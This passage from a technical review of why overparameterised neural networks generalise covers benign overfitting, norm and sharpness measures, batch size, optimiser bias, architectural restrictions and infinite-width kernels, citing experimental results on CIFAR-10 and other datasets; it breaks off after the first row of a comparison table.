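Knowing which fit gradient descent reaches doesn't tell us whether that fit predicts well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm solution overfits but still predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions.

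The inputs should vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. The few strong directions contain most of the useful signal. To fit the noise in the targets, the model can use the weak directions. New inputs hardly vary along these, so the stored noise has little effect on predictions. If there are k strong directions, n training examples and noise of variance σ², the noise adds an expected squared error of about

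σ²·(k/n + n/R), with R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th weak direction. R is an effective count of the weak directions. If all of them have the same variance, it equals their number.

With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the noise adds about 0.01σ² + 0.01σ², ignoring constant factors. With 10,000 weak directions, the second term rises to 0.1σ². Bartlett and colleagues proved that the formula is also a lower bound, up to a constant factor, so benign overfitting in this setting requires far more weak directions than training examples.

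The total variance must also be small compared with n times the variance of the strongest direction. Otherwise the model spreads the signal over the weak directions too, and its predictions on new inputs shrink towards zero.

If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and their distribution stays fixed as n grows, these conditions hold only when the variances decay at a rate within a narrow range. The conditions are much easier to meet if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n, and the inputs include a little noise of equal variance in every direction.

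This theory is hard to apply directly to MNIST or CIFAR-10. A linear model on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can't fit 50,000 arbitrary targets. The theory could apply to the features a network computes, but training changes those features. The theory still shows that heavy overparameterisation can make a perfect fit to noise harmless, which the classical account didn't predict.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives similar conditions for perfect fits that minimise norms other than the Euclidean one. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves that benign overfitting also occurs for a family of such norms without requiring Gaussian inputs. It also finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can give very different results, even for the well-studied fit that minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Images aren't Gaussian, so results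 proved only for Gaussian inputs may not carry over to them.

### Normalised loss in trained networks

If small norms or large margins explain generalisation, they should predict which of several trained networks does best on test images. Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, tested this on networks with zero training error. Their main network for CIFAR-10 had two convolutional layers with 24 filters each, one fully connected layer and no batch normalisation. It had 154,464 weights, about three per training image. Liao and colleagues don't mention weight decay.

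Changing the starting point can produce networks that fit the same data but generalise differently. In one set of experiments, some networks were trained first on partly random labels and then on the true ones, while others started from larger random weights. In a five-layer network with batch normalisation and no augmentation, test accuracy was worse with more random labels in the first stage and with larger starting weights. The architecture, the optimiser's settings and the final training error were the same throughout. As in linear regression started at (5, 0), part of the starting point survives training and can harm generalisation.

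Liao and colleagues then divided each layer's weights by their norm. This leaves the predictions unchanged but removes the growth in scale that drives the ordinary loss to zero. For the three-layer network, the training and test losses after normalisation fell almost exactly on a straight line (slope 0.84, R² 0.9998). Before normalisation, there was no clear relationship between them. Among networks stopped at the same ordinary training loss, test error rose with the product of the layers' norms.

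Liao and colleagues conclude that classical generalisation bounds are surprisingly tight once the loss is normalised, but the closeness of the normalised training and test losses is weak evidence for this. All the normalised losses are close to ln 10, the loss when every class gets the same score. In one of their MNIST networks, normalisation reduced the average score of the most likely class from 60.6 to 0.027. With scores that small, the training and test losses have to be nearly equal whatever the network has learned. A network trained on random labels fell on the same line of test loss against training loss as the others, even though it had zero training error and chance-level test error.

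The ranking is more informative. When all the scores s_i are close to zero, the cross-entropy loss on an image of class c is approximately

ln 10 − (s_c − average of all ten scores).

The normalised training loss therefore mainly measures the average lead of the correct class with the scale of the weights divided out, which is close to an average margin. In these experiments, networks with a lower normalised training loss tended to have a lower test error, so something like a margin predicted generalisation when the networks differed mainly in their starting point.

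### Comparisons across many networks

The prediction is much less reliable when other settings change. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They varied the width, depth, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay and dropout, so many of the networks were explicitly regularised. They trained each network until its cross-entropy reached the same low threshold, and compared the generalisation gap with more than 40 proposed measures of complexity.

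For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher measure also had the larger gap. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. Because the overall figure can be misleading, they also averaged over comparisons in which only one setting changed. A measure that tracked network depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36 overall but only 0.11 on this stricter average.

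Many norm-based measures correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, so networks that scored as more complex tended to generalise better. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which appears in a well-known margin bound, did especially badly. (A layer's spectral norm is the most its weight matrix can stretch an input.) Measures of sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, did best overall.

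*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that averaging a measure's results hides its failures. A measure that explains generalisation should predict the effect of every kind of change between training runs, so the paper judges each measure by its worst case. It compares 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each measure got the direction of the effect wrong every time for at least one kind of change.

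By this strict standard, most measures reliably predicted the benefit of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effects of changing the width or depth. Measures based on norms did better than the others when the learning rate changed. Norms may therefore be informative about networks of one design but still fail when the design changes, much as the kernel norms on MNIST failed when the features changed.

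Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a valid bound need not identify a cause. Doubling a linear classifier's weights after training raises any bound that grows with their norm, but leaves the predictions and test error unchanged. The norm can indicate that the data are easy to separate without being the reason for good predictions. Dividing by the norm, as margins do, avoids this problem, but a margin also depends jointly on the data, the architecture and the optimiser.

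### Bounds that must hold for many networks at once

Many of these measures come from uniform-convergence bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error for every predictor in some set at once. When the set contains all networks of a given size, the bounds are useless for the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter argued that uniform convergence can fail even when the set contains only the networks that SGD finds on typical training data.

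In a small linear example, each input has one signal value, 0.1 for the positive class and −0.1 for the negative class, followed by 10,000 random noise values. Each noise value has variance 0.0002, so the squared noise values add up to about 2. Training takes a single gradient step from zero weights on 100 examples, which sets the weights to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

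On a new input, the signal contributes 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the score of the correct class. The noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input, so their contributions mostly cancel and add only about ±0.2, which puts the test error below one in a million. A training input scores about 3 because its own noise is part of the weights and adds another 2.

If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training inputs but keep the signals and labels, the stored noise counts against the correct class, and each score falls to about 1 − 2 = −1. The classifier then gets all 100 examples wrong. But the noise is symmetric, so this reversed training set was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

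A uniform-convergence bound has to hold for nearly all training sets and, on each of them, for every classifier in the set. It therefore has to cover this classifier on the reversed data, where its error is 100% even though its true error is almost zero. That gap keeps the bound from being much below 1, even when the set contains only classifiers that training produces.

The example proves that such bounds can fail, but not that they must fail for networks trained on images. Dziugaite and colleagues cite some evidence of a problem in practice, from experiments in which leading bounds grew with the size of the training set while the actual generalisation error shrank.

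The argument doesn't apply to bounds that cover only predictors with zero error on the training set at hand, because the classifier doesn't fit the reversed data. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* proves guarantees of this kind for linear regression. Extending them to deep networks would still require a suitable measure of complexity, and none was found in the large comparisons.

Guarantees based on stability limit how much a predictor changes when one training example is replaced, so they don't need to cover a whole set of predictors. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, follows this change through training and shows that a predictor generalises if the change stays small. Katende also argues, with a sketched proof, that stability can't explain every perfect fit that generalises. In benign overfitting, replacing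 one noisy example can shift the minimum-norm solution along the weak directions, which substantially changes its predictions at some possible inputs while its average error on new data remains low.

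## What changes when the optimiser is changed

Theory doesn't settle how much the optimiser contributes to test accuracy, so researchers have also tested this by experiment. They fit the same network design to the same training data with different optimisers, reach zero training error with each, and compare test accuracies. Any difference must come from which perfect fit each optimiser found, and is called optimiser bias.

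Comparing optimisers can mislead if one has worse settings than another. This is a real risk because researchers have mostly tuned standard settings for SGD with small batches. Equal test accuracies could mean that the search method hardly matters, or that the methods share a bias, for instance because they all start from small random weights and move downhill on the loss.

### Batch size

SGD estimates the gradient from a small batch of images, so each step contains a random error called gradient noise. Larger batches average out more of this noise. If the noise helps SGD find solutions that generalise well, test accuracy should fall as batch size increases.

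*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) compares networks trained with Adam using batches of either 256 images or a tenth of the training set. Training continued until the loss stopped improving, and average training accuracy was at least 99.1% in every case. The larger batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for a fully connected network on MNIST, by 2.0 and 2.8 points for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and by 3.1 and 5.3 points on CIFAR-100. All the networks used batch normalisation, and the convolutional ones also used dropout.

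Small batches seemed to matter mainly early in training. Keskar and colleagues saved a copy of a network after each of 100 small-batch epochs and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies saved after a few epochs did no better than networks trained with large batches from the start, while later copies reached good accuracy.

However, larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) compared batches of 128 and 4,096 images, and corrected the large-batch training in three stages. First they increased the step size. The variance of the random part of an update is proportional to η²/M, where η is the step size and M is the batch size, so a batch 32 times larger needs steps √32, or about 5.7, times larger to keep that variance the same. Next they calculated the batch normalisation statistics over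 groups of 128 images. Finally they trained for 32 times as many epochs, to match the number of updates in the small-batch training. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent, and each correction includes the previous ones.

| Network and dataset | Batch of 128 | Batch of 4,096 | Larger steps | Smaller normalisation groups | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.55 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
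| Small AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.40 | 88.20 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.10 | 88.60 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |

When trained for the same number of updates, networks using large batches did slightly better than those using small ones. Hoffer and colleagues observed that the weights' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, and suggest that good fits lie far from the start. This agrees with Keskar and colleagues' finding that their small-batch networks ended 3 to 10 times as far from the start as their large-batch ones.

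These results show that large batches aren't harmful in themselves. They don't show that noise is unimportant, because the larger steps deliberately restored it.

A more recent experiment is closer to unregularised training but also fails to separate batch size from the number of updates. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) trained a convolutional network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or dropout. Test accuracy fell from 85.5% with batches of 32 to 83.3% with batches of 2,048, and training accuracy was 100% in both cases. But every run lasted 80 epochs, which is about 125,000 updates for the small batches and 2,000 for the large ones. Other settings may also matter far more than batch size. In Johannsen's width experiment, a network with the same number of weights (814,122) also fitted the training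 data perfectly but reached only 65.8% test accuracy.

### Training without gradient noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, 2021) computed every gradient on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to remove the noise altogether. Their networks used batch normalisation, weight decay and random crops and flips. Full-batch training did very badly with settings designed for SGD, so they changed the settings step by step. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent.

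| Training method | Updates | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 | 94.42 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 | 46.95 |
| Full batch, longer training and new step sizes | 3,000 | 87.36 | 89.36 |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 | 92.55 |
| The same with a gradient penalty and doubled steps | 3,000 | 95.54 | 93.86 |
| The same with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68 | 93.91 |

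Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length without changing its direction. This keeps training stable, and for ResNet-18 it brought the full-batch training loss close to that of SGD. With clipping, full-batch training was still about 1.9 percentage points less accurate than SGD for both networks. This gap is probably the best estimate here of how much gradient noise improves accuracy when both methods fit the training data equally well. The other 18 points of ResNet-18's original shortfall came from poor optimisation.

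The gradient penalty imitates a known side effect of SGD. Earlier work by Barrett and Dherin, and by Smith and colleagues, had shown that SGD with step size τ approximately follows the smooth downhill path of a modified loss,

L(θ) + (τ/4) × (average over batches of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖²),

where L_B is the loss on one batch. The second term favours weights at which every batch has a small gradient, so that the batches agree there is little left to improve. When Geiping and colleagues added the penalty to full-batch training, along with larger steps, ResNet-18 matched SGD and VGG-16 came within 0.5 points. Adding the penalty to SGD itself made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already has the same effect implicitly.

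"Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization" also compares full-batch training with SGD without data augmentation, which leaves nothing random in the full-batch training. Full-batch training reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for SGD at its usual settings and 90.1% for SGD after retuning. Retuning therefore improved SGD by 5.8 points, far more than the 0.9 points that still separated the two methods.

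Geiping and colleagues showed that high accuracy doesn't require gradient noise, but they replaced the noise with an explicit penalty and kept weight decay, so their result doesn't show that unregularised full-batch training would do equally well. The most direct evidence for plain networks is older and less detailed. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) remarks that full-batch conjugate gradient descent behaved almost identically to SGD.

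### Flat and sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues explain the benefit of noise by the shape of the loss around the final weights. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. On their account, noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima but not out of flat ones. Flat minima should generalise better because their weights can be specified less precisely, and so in fewer bits, which connects flatness to the guarantees based on compressed size.

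They measured sharpness as

100 × (highest loss nearby − loss at the minimum) / (1 + loss at the minimum),

where "nearby" allows each weight w to change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the average was 29 with small batches and 707 with large ones. On MNIST it was 1.2 and 205. Another common measure is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, which is the top eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). Johannsen estimated it at 0.19 for a network trained with batches of 32 and 2.24 with batches of 1,024.

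Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, object that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing any prediction. Take a network with one hidden unit and two weights,

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x),

and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive weights the square loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², so (1, 1) is a perfect fit. Doubling the first weight and halving the second gives (2, ½), which produces the same output for every input. But the largest curvature at a perfect fit is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which depends on how the two weights share the work.

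| Weights | Function for positive inputs | Largest curvature | Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | f(x) = x | 4 | 0.01 |
| (2, ½) | f(x) = x | 8.5 | 0.04 |
| (10, 0.1) | f(x) = x | 200 | 1 |

The curvature can be made arbitrarily large in this way, so a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one. Measuring the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, this volume is infinite around every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, because the region extends along all the equivalent weight settings.

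The objection rules out raw sharpness as a cause of good generalisation. Sharpness could still be a useful predictor if training tends to produce weights of similar scale. It did best overall in the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Researchers have tried to correct sharpness for the scale of the weights, but rescaling individual neurons can still change many of these measures, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes.

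Even sharpness measures that rescaling can't change don't predict generalisation reliably. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found a clearly positive correlation only in restricted settings, such as residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one particular combination of augmentations. The correlation disappeared when all the models were compared together. Keskar and colleagues had earlier found that, with augmentation, their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones, although the large-batch network still had a sharpness of 469.

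In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested whether flatness explains generalisation in two-layer networks trained with methods that deliberately minimise sharpness. They found that the outcome depends on the data and the architecture. In some cases, the flattest fits provably generalise. In others, some of the flattest fits generalise badly and the methods fail. In a third group, some of the flattest fits also generalise badly, but the methods still find good ones, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

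### Step size

Step size can make gradient descent favour flat minima even without noise. Near a minimum, each step with step size τ multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature a by 1 − τa. If a is greater than 2/τ, the distance grows with each step and the weights can't settle there. In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.3 gives a limit of 6.7, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 4, but not at (2, ½), where it is 8.5.

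In this example, the step size affects only which of two descriptions of the same function training reaches. In a larger network, flatter minima may also correspond to different functions, so the step size can affect test accuracy. Geiping and colleagues cite findings that, in practice, the curvature rises during full-batch training until it nears the limit, at which point the loss suddenly jumps and then recovers.

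Step size also has a gentler effect below the limit. With only one batch, the modified loss that Barrett and Dherin derived becomes

L(θ) + (τ/4)‖∇L(θ)‖².

A one-weight loss, L = ½aw², shows where the extra term comes from. If τa = 0.1, one gradient descent step of size τ multiplies w by 0.9. Continuously following the gradient of the original loss for time τ multiplies w by 0.9048. Doing the same with the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003, which is much closer to the actual step.

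The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, which includes every fit with zero training loss. The SGD version is also zero at these fits, because every batch has a zero gradient there. Neither version can therefore favour one zero-loss fit over another. They can only influence which fit training reaches by changing the path it takes before the loss reaches zero.

### Thirteen optimisers on one network

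Changing the whole method is a broader test than changing the batch or step size. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained VGG13, a 13-layer relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 with 11 gradient methods and 2 others. The methods included L-BFGS, which estimates curvature to choose its steps, and ProxProp, which finds its search direction by solving least-squares problems. Huang and colleagues don't state whether the network had normalisation layers.

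All 13 methods generalised far better than a linear model on pixel values and their pairwise products. The linear model, which had about 298,000 weights, also fitted the training images perfectly but reached only 49% test accuracy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisers differ, but conclude that implicit regularisation comes largely from the shape of the loss rather than the choice of optimiser.

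The result makes it unlikely that good generalisation depends on a peculiarity of SGD. It doesn't rule out a bias common to all 13 methods, because even the two without ordinary gradients improve the weights step by step. (Drawing weights at random avoids this problem.)

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that good minima occupy much more of the weight space than bad ones. On SVHN, they estimated that the low-loss regions around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. Ratios this large arise easily with many weights, since a region 10% wider in each of a million directions has a volume about 10^41,000 times larger. Huang and colleagues leave open how to define volume so that rescaling the weights doesn't change it.

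### Reaching bad fits on purpose

Huang and colleagues showed that it is easy to find networks that fit the training set perfectly but generalise badly, by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on extra images. On SVHN, a residual network reached 97.1% test accuracy with normal training and 28.2% with the extra term, starting from the same weights and fitting the training set perfectly both times. Ordinary training may therefore not generalise simply because bad solutions are rare or too far away to reach. However, the extra term changes what training minimises as well as how it searches.

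Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, changed only the starting weights. They made several copies of each training image, set a random subset of pixels in each copy to zero, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the true labels. Building this bad starting point requires no true labels.

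The table shows the average percentage test accuracy over five runs on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, which has batch normalisation and residual connections. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% throughout.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

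When SGD is used without any additions, the random-label start lowers accuracy by almost 29 percentage points. From that start, SGD moves the weights by only about 21% of their final length, compared with 95% from a random start. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for VGG-16 and two other architectures, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by as much as 40 points.

Any one of the three additions largely rescues training. Weight decay and augmentation each leave a gap of about 4 points, while momentum leaves almost none. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is much more important than researchers assumed, because it also guides the search far from any perfect fit. But momentum isn't a penalty and adds no data, and it may help mainly by lengthening the steps. Carrying over 0.9 of each step can make the total movement up to ten times larger when successive gradients point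 the same way. Liu and colleagues used a standard step-size schedule and acknowledge that unusually large steps might also let plain SGD escape.

The results show that SGD has no strong tendency to leave bad regions, so part of its success comes from starting somewhere better. The starting point, which this report counts as part of optimiser bias, made a much larger difference than batch size did in the comparisons above where both networks fitted the training data. The results also don't show that ordinary training needs explicit regularisation, because plain SGD reached 84.8% from a random start without it.

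Once the training loss is exactly zero, ordinary SGD stops changing the network. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tested whether adding fresh random errors to the labels at each step could start it changing again. The experiment used two networks that already had 100% training accuracy. One had 76% test accuracy after full-batch training, and the other had 48% after training on random labels. With label noise, the first reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1 percentage point of it.

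Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, worked out where this noise leads under square loss. Among the perfect fits, the weights are stable only where the average of

‖∇_θ f(xᵢ)‖²

over the training examples is at a local minimum. This quantity measures how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the weights. In the two-weight example it equals w₁² + w₂², so label noise would move the weights from (2, ½) to (1, 1).

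### The scale of the starting weights

Random starts also differ in scale, and Liao and colleagues found that larger starting weights lowered test accuracy in networks with the same final training error. Blanc and colleagues give a simpler example in which the starting scale determines whether the trained model generalises. The task is to recover a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, using a product UUᵀ in which U is large enough to represent matrices of any rank.

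When SGD started from a large matrix (the identity), it soon fitted all the measurements, but its test error stayed high. With label noise the test error fell to zero, although this took much longer. Li and colleagues had already shown that label noise isn't needed if U starts small enough, because training then tends towards low rank, as it does in matrix factorisation. A large start leaves a component that the measurements don't correct, much like the starting weights (5, 0) in linear regression.

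Blanc and colleagues saw a similar dependence in ReLU networks with one hidden layer trained on 12 points. Without label noise, five random starts led to five visibly different curves through the points. With label noise, all ten starts led to simple curves.

### Measuring implicit regularisation directly

Comparing test accuracies can reveal a bias but not what the optimiser prefers. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the preference by treating it as a hidden penalty. They assume that the trained weights minimise L + λR, where L is the training loss, R is a candidate penalty and λ is its unknown strength. At the minimum the two gradients must cancel:

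∇L + λ∇R = 0.

Both gradients can be calculated, so only λ is unknown. Suppose a weight of 2 has a loss gradient of −0.4, and the candidate penalty is the squared weight, with gradient 4. Then λ must be 0.1. In a network with many weights, the method finds the λ that best fits all the gradients and measures how much of the loss gradient the penalty explains.

The method recovered known penalties on ReLU networks quite accurately, except when they were very weak or very strong. It also recovered the implicit effect of early stopping in linear regression. If training starts at zero with step size η, stopping after t steps has the same effect in a direction of variance s as a squared-weight penalty of strength

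s / ((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1).

With s = 1 and η = 0.01, the penalty's strength falls from 0.58 after 100 steps to 0.007 after 500 steps.

Dropout was harder to describe with a squared-weight penalty, which explained only a small part of the loss gradient in networks trained on MNIST. Retraining with the estimated penalty in place of dropout didn't reproduce the original test performance.

This version of the method can't measure a preference among fits with zero training loss. The loss gradient is zero at every such fit, so the estimated strength is zero too. In the linear regression example, the estimated penalty would be zero at both (1, 2) and (5, 0), although only (1, 2) has the smallest norm.

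Rudoler and colleagues have a second version that avoids this by comparing the steps taken during training with the smooth downhill path. They used it to estimate the penalty that Barrett and Dherin attribute to step size, and compared it with the predicted strength of τ/4. They also reproduced the earlier finding that a stronger penalty goes with higher test accuracy. This version could be applied to plain networks as they train to a perfect fit, but it can only estimate penalties that someone has already proposed. The counterexamples by Razin and Cohen and by Vardi and Shamir suggest that a simple function of the weights may not be enough.

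## What the architecture contributes

Without regularisation, two of Zhang and colleagues' convolutional networks, the small AlexNet and the plain Inception, beat the best fully connected network by 24 and 30 percentage points in test accuracy on CIFAR-10. All three fitted the training images perfectly and were trained with the same optimiser, so the choice of optimiser can't explain the gap. The architecture might matter because it determines which functions the weights most readily produce, or because gradient descent behaves differently in different networks.

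### Locality and weight sharing

A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with restrictions on its weights. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, illustrate this with an image of two rows and three columns and a 2×2 filter with weights f₁ to f₄. If we list the six pixels row by row, the layer multiplies them by the matrix

[ f₁ f₂ 0 f₃ f₄ 0 ]
[ 0 f₁ f₂ 0 f₃ f₄ ]

A fully connected layer would have 12 independent weights here. Locality sets four of them to zero, because each output depends on only one 2×2 patch. Weight sharing gives both rows the same values, which reduces the remaining eight weights to four. A large enough fully connected network can have the same pattern of weights, so it can compute anything the convolutional network can.

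Both restrictions suit photographs. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same edge or surface, so a small patch can contain a useful pattern, and an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. If the image shifts, the output of a convolutional layer shifts with it. Many networks then use global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions, so the final scores hardly depend on where a pattern appears.

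If we rearrange the pixels of every training and test image in the same way, a fully connected network learns just as well, but a convolutional network does much worse.

### Removing the restrictions one at a time

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, measured the value of a convolutional network's two restrictions, weight sharing and local connectivity, by removing them in turn. The locally connected version keeps the convolutional network's connections but gives each position its own weights. The fully connected version adds all the missing connections. The deep design has eight convolutional layers and the shallow design has one, each followed by two fully connected layers.

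These networks all used batch normalisation and strong data augmentation. Neyshabur also tried weight decay and dropout, keeping the settings that did best on validation images. The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy in per cent after 4,000 epochs.

| Version | Deep: weights | Deep: accuracy | Shallow: weights | Shallow: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1.45 million | 89.8 | 138 million | 87.1 |
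| Locally connected | 3.42 million | 86.1 | 147 million | 85.9 |
| Fully connected | 256 million | 63.6 | 256 million | 78.6 |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in the deep design and 1.2 in the shallow one. Removing locality as well lowered it by a further 22.5 and 7.2 points. The shallow versions differ only in their first layer, so that layer's connections account for the 8.4-point gap. Augmentation may make weight sharing look less valuable than it is, because a network trained on a pattern at many positions can learn it separately at each one.

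Neyshabur then tried to make a fully connected network learn local connectivity. The method, β-LASSO, penalises the absolute size of the weights and, after every step, sets any weight below a threshold to zero. It raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy from 78.6% to 85.2%, almost that of the locally connected version. The penalty alone gave 82.5%. Most of each first-layer unit's remaining weights connected to pixels that were close together, although the method has no information about which pixels are neighbours.

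The training images therefore contain enough information for a network to discover locality, but ordinary SGD makes little use of it. The filters it learned stayed dense, with similar values at nearby pixels. The fully connected network lacked a preference for few connections, which an explicit penalty supplied here. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) instead penalises differences between weights. With heavy augmentation, this led a fully connected network to learn local filters that repeat across the image, much like a convolution.

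Neyshabur explains the advantage of convolution by description length. Describing a network means listing its distinct weights and which connection uses each one. Locality and weight sharing shorten this description, but sharing saves bits only if its pattern is simple, as in a convolution. This suggests that designs able to fit the data with few weights should also generalise best when they are much larger than necessary. Neyshabur found that four designs ranked the same way on both measures across three datasets, with a residual network first, then the deep and shallow convolutional networks, then a fully connected one.

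### Fully connected networks at scale

More data and training can make up for the missing restrictions. Bachmann and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six blocks of width 1,024, using layer normalisation and label smoothing, which softens the usual all-or-nothing targets. The better of the two designs also had residual connections, and its test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

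| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, no augmentation | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-10 only, with augmentation | 75.4 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, no augmentation | 69.9 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, with augmentation | 91.5 |
| The same with 12 blocks | 94.2 |

For comparison, ResNet-18 reached 93.2% with augmentation and no pre-training. The version of ImageNet used for pre-training has about 12 million photographs, 240 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set. Without augmentation, the pre-trained network was still less accurate than one trained only on augmented CIFAR-10 images. Convolution with pooling already provides much of the tolerance to shifts that a network would otherwise learn from augmentation.

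Fully connected networks had needed similar help before. *How far can we go without convolution* (Lin, Memisevic and Konda, 2015) reports about 70% accuracy with unsupervised pre-training and narrow linear layers, and 78% after adding deformed copies of the training images.

Bachmann and colleagues also found that larger batches considerably improved their networks' accuracy, the opposite of the usual finding for convolutional networks. The optimiser's bias can therefore depend on the architecture, and batch-size results for one kind of network may not hold for another.

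### Networks of infinite width

Theorists can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the search more cleanly by letting the width of every layer grow to infinity. In this limit, the architecture and the scale of the random weights determine a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between images.

The output of a network with random weights is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. With many independent contributions, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The random network is then a Gaussian process, and its kernel is the covariance, which measures how strongly the outputs for two images vary together. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, and two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the covariance is

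(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π,

if we scale it to be 1 for identical inputs. It is 0.61 at 60 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. To predict the label of a new image, one averages over all the random functions that agree with the training data. This gives kernel regression, and it doesn't involve training any weights by gradient descent.

Gradient descent on all the layers leads to a different kernel. Let u_j be the network's current output for training image j, and y_j its target. Under square loss with very small steps, the output for image i changes at the rate

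du_i/dt = −Σ_j H_ij (u_j − y_j), with H_ij = ∇f(x_i)·∇f(x_j),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. H_ij measures how much correcting the output for image j also changes the output for image i. In an ordinary network, H changes during training. In a very wide one, the weights move so little that H stays practically constant, and its starting value hardly depends on the random draw. This constant kernel is the neural tangent kernel.

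Training to zero loss then gives the same predictions as kernel regression, if the initial outputs are close to zero. This is the same minimum-norm fit as in linear regression, using features that the architecture fixes before training. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that the predictions of a wide enough finite ReLU network come arbitrarily close to those of kernel regression.

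### Finite networks compared with fixed kernels

A kernel's accuracy on real images shows how much a network can achieve without learning features. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared kernels with finite networks on CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, with or without global average pooling. The finite networks in the table are plain ones, trained without weight decay or augmentation until they correctly classified over 99% of a sample of training images. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

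| Predictor | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finite network, cross-entropy | 55.0 | 64.3 | 83.7 |
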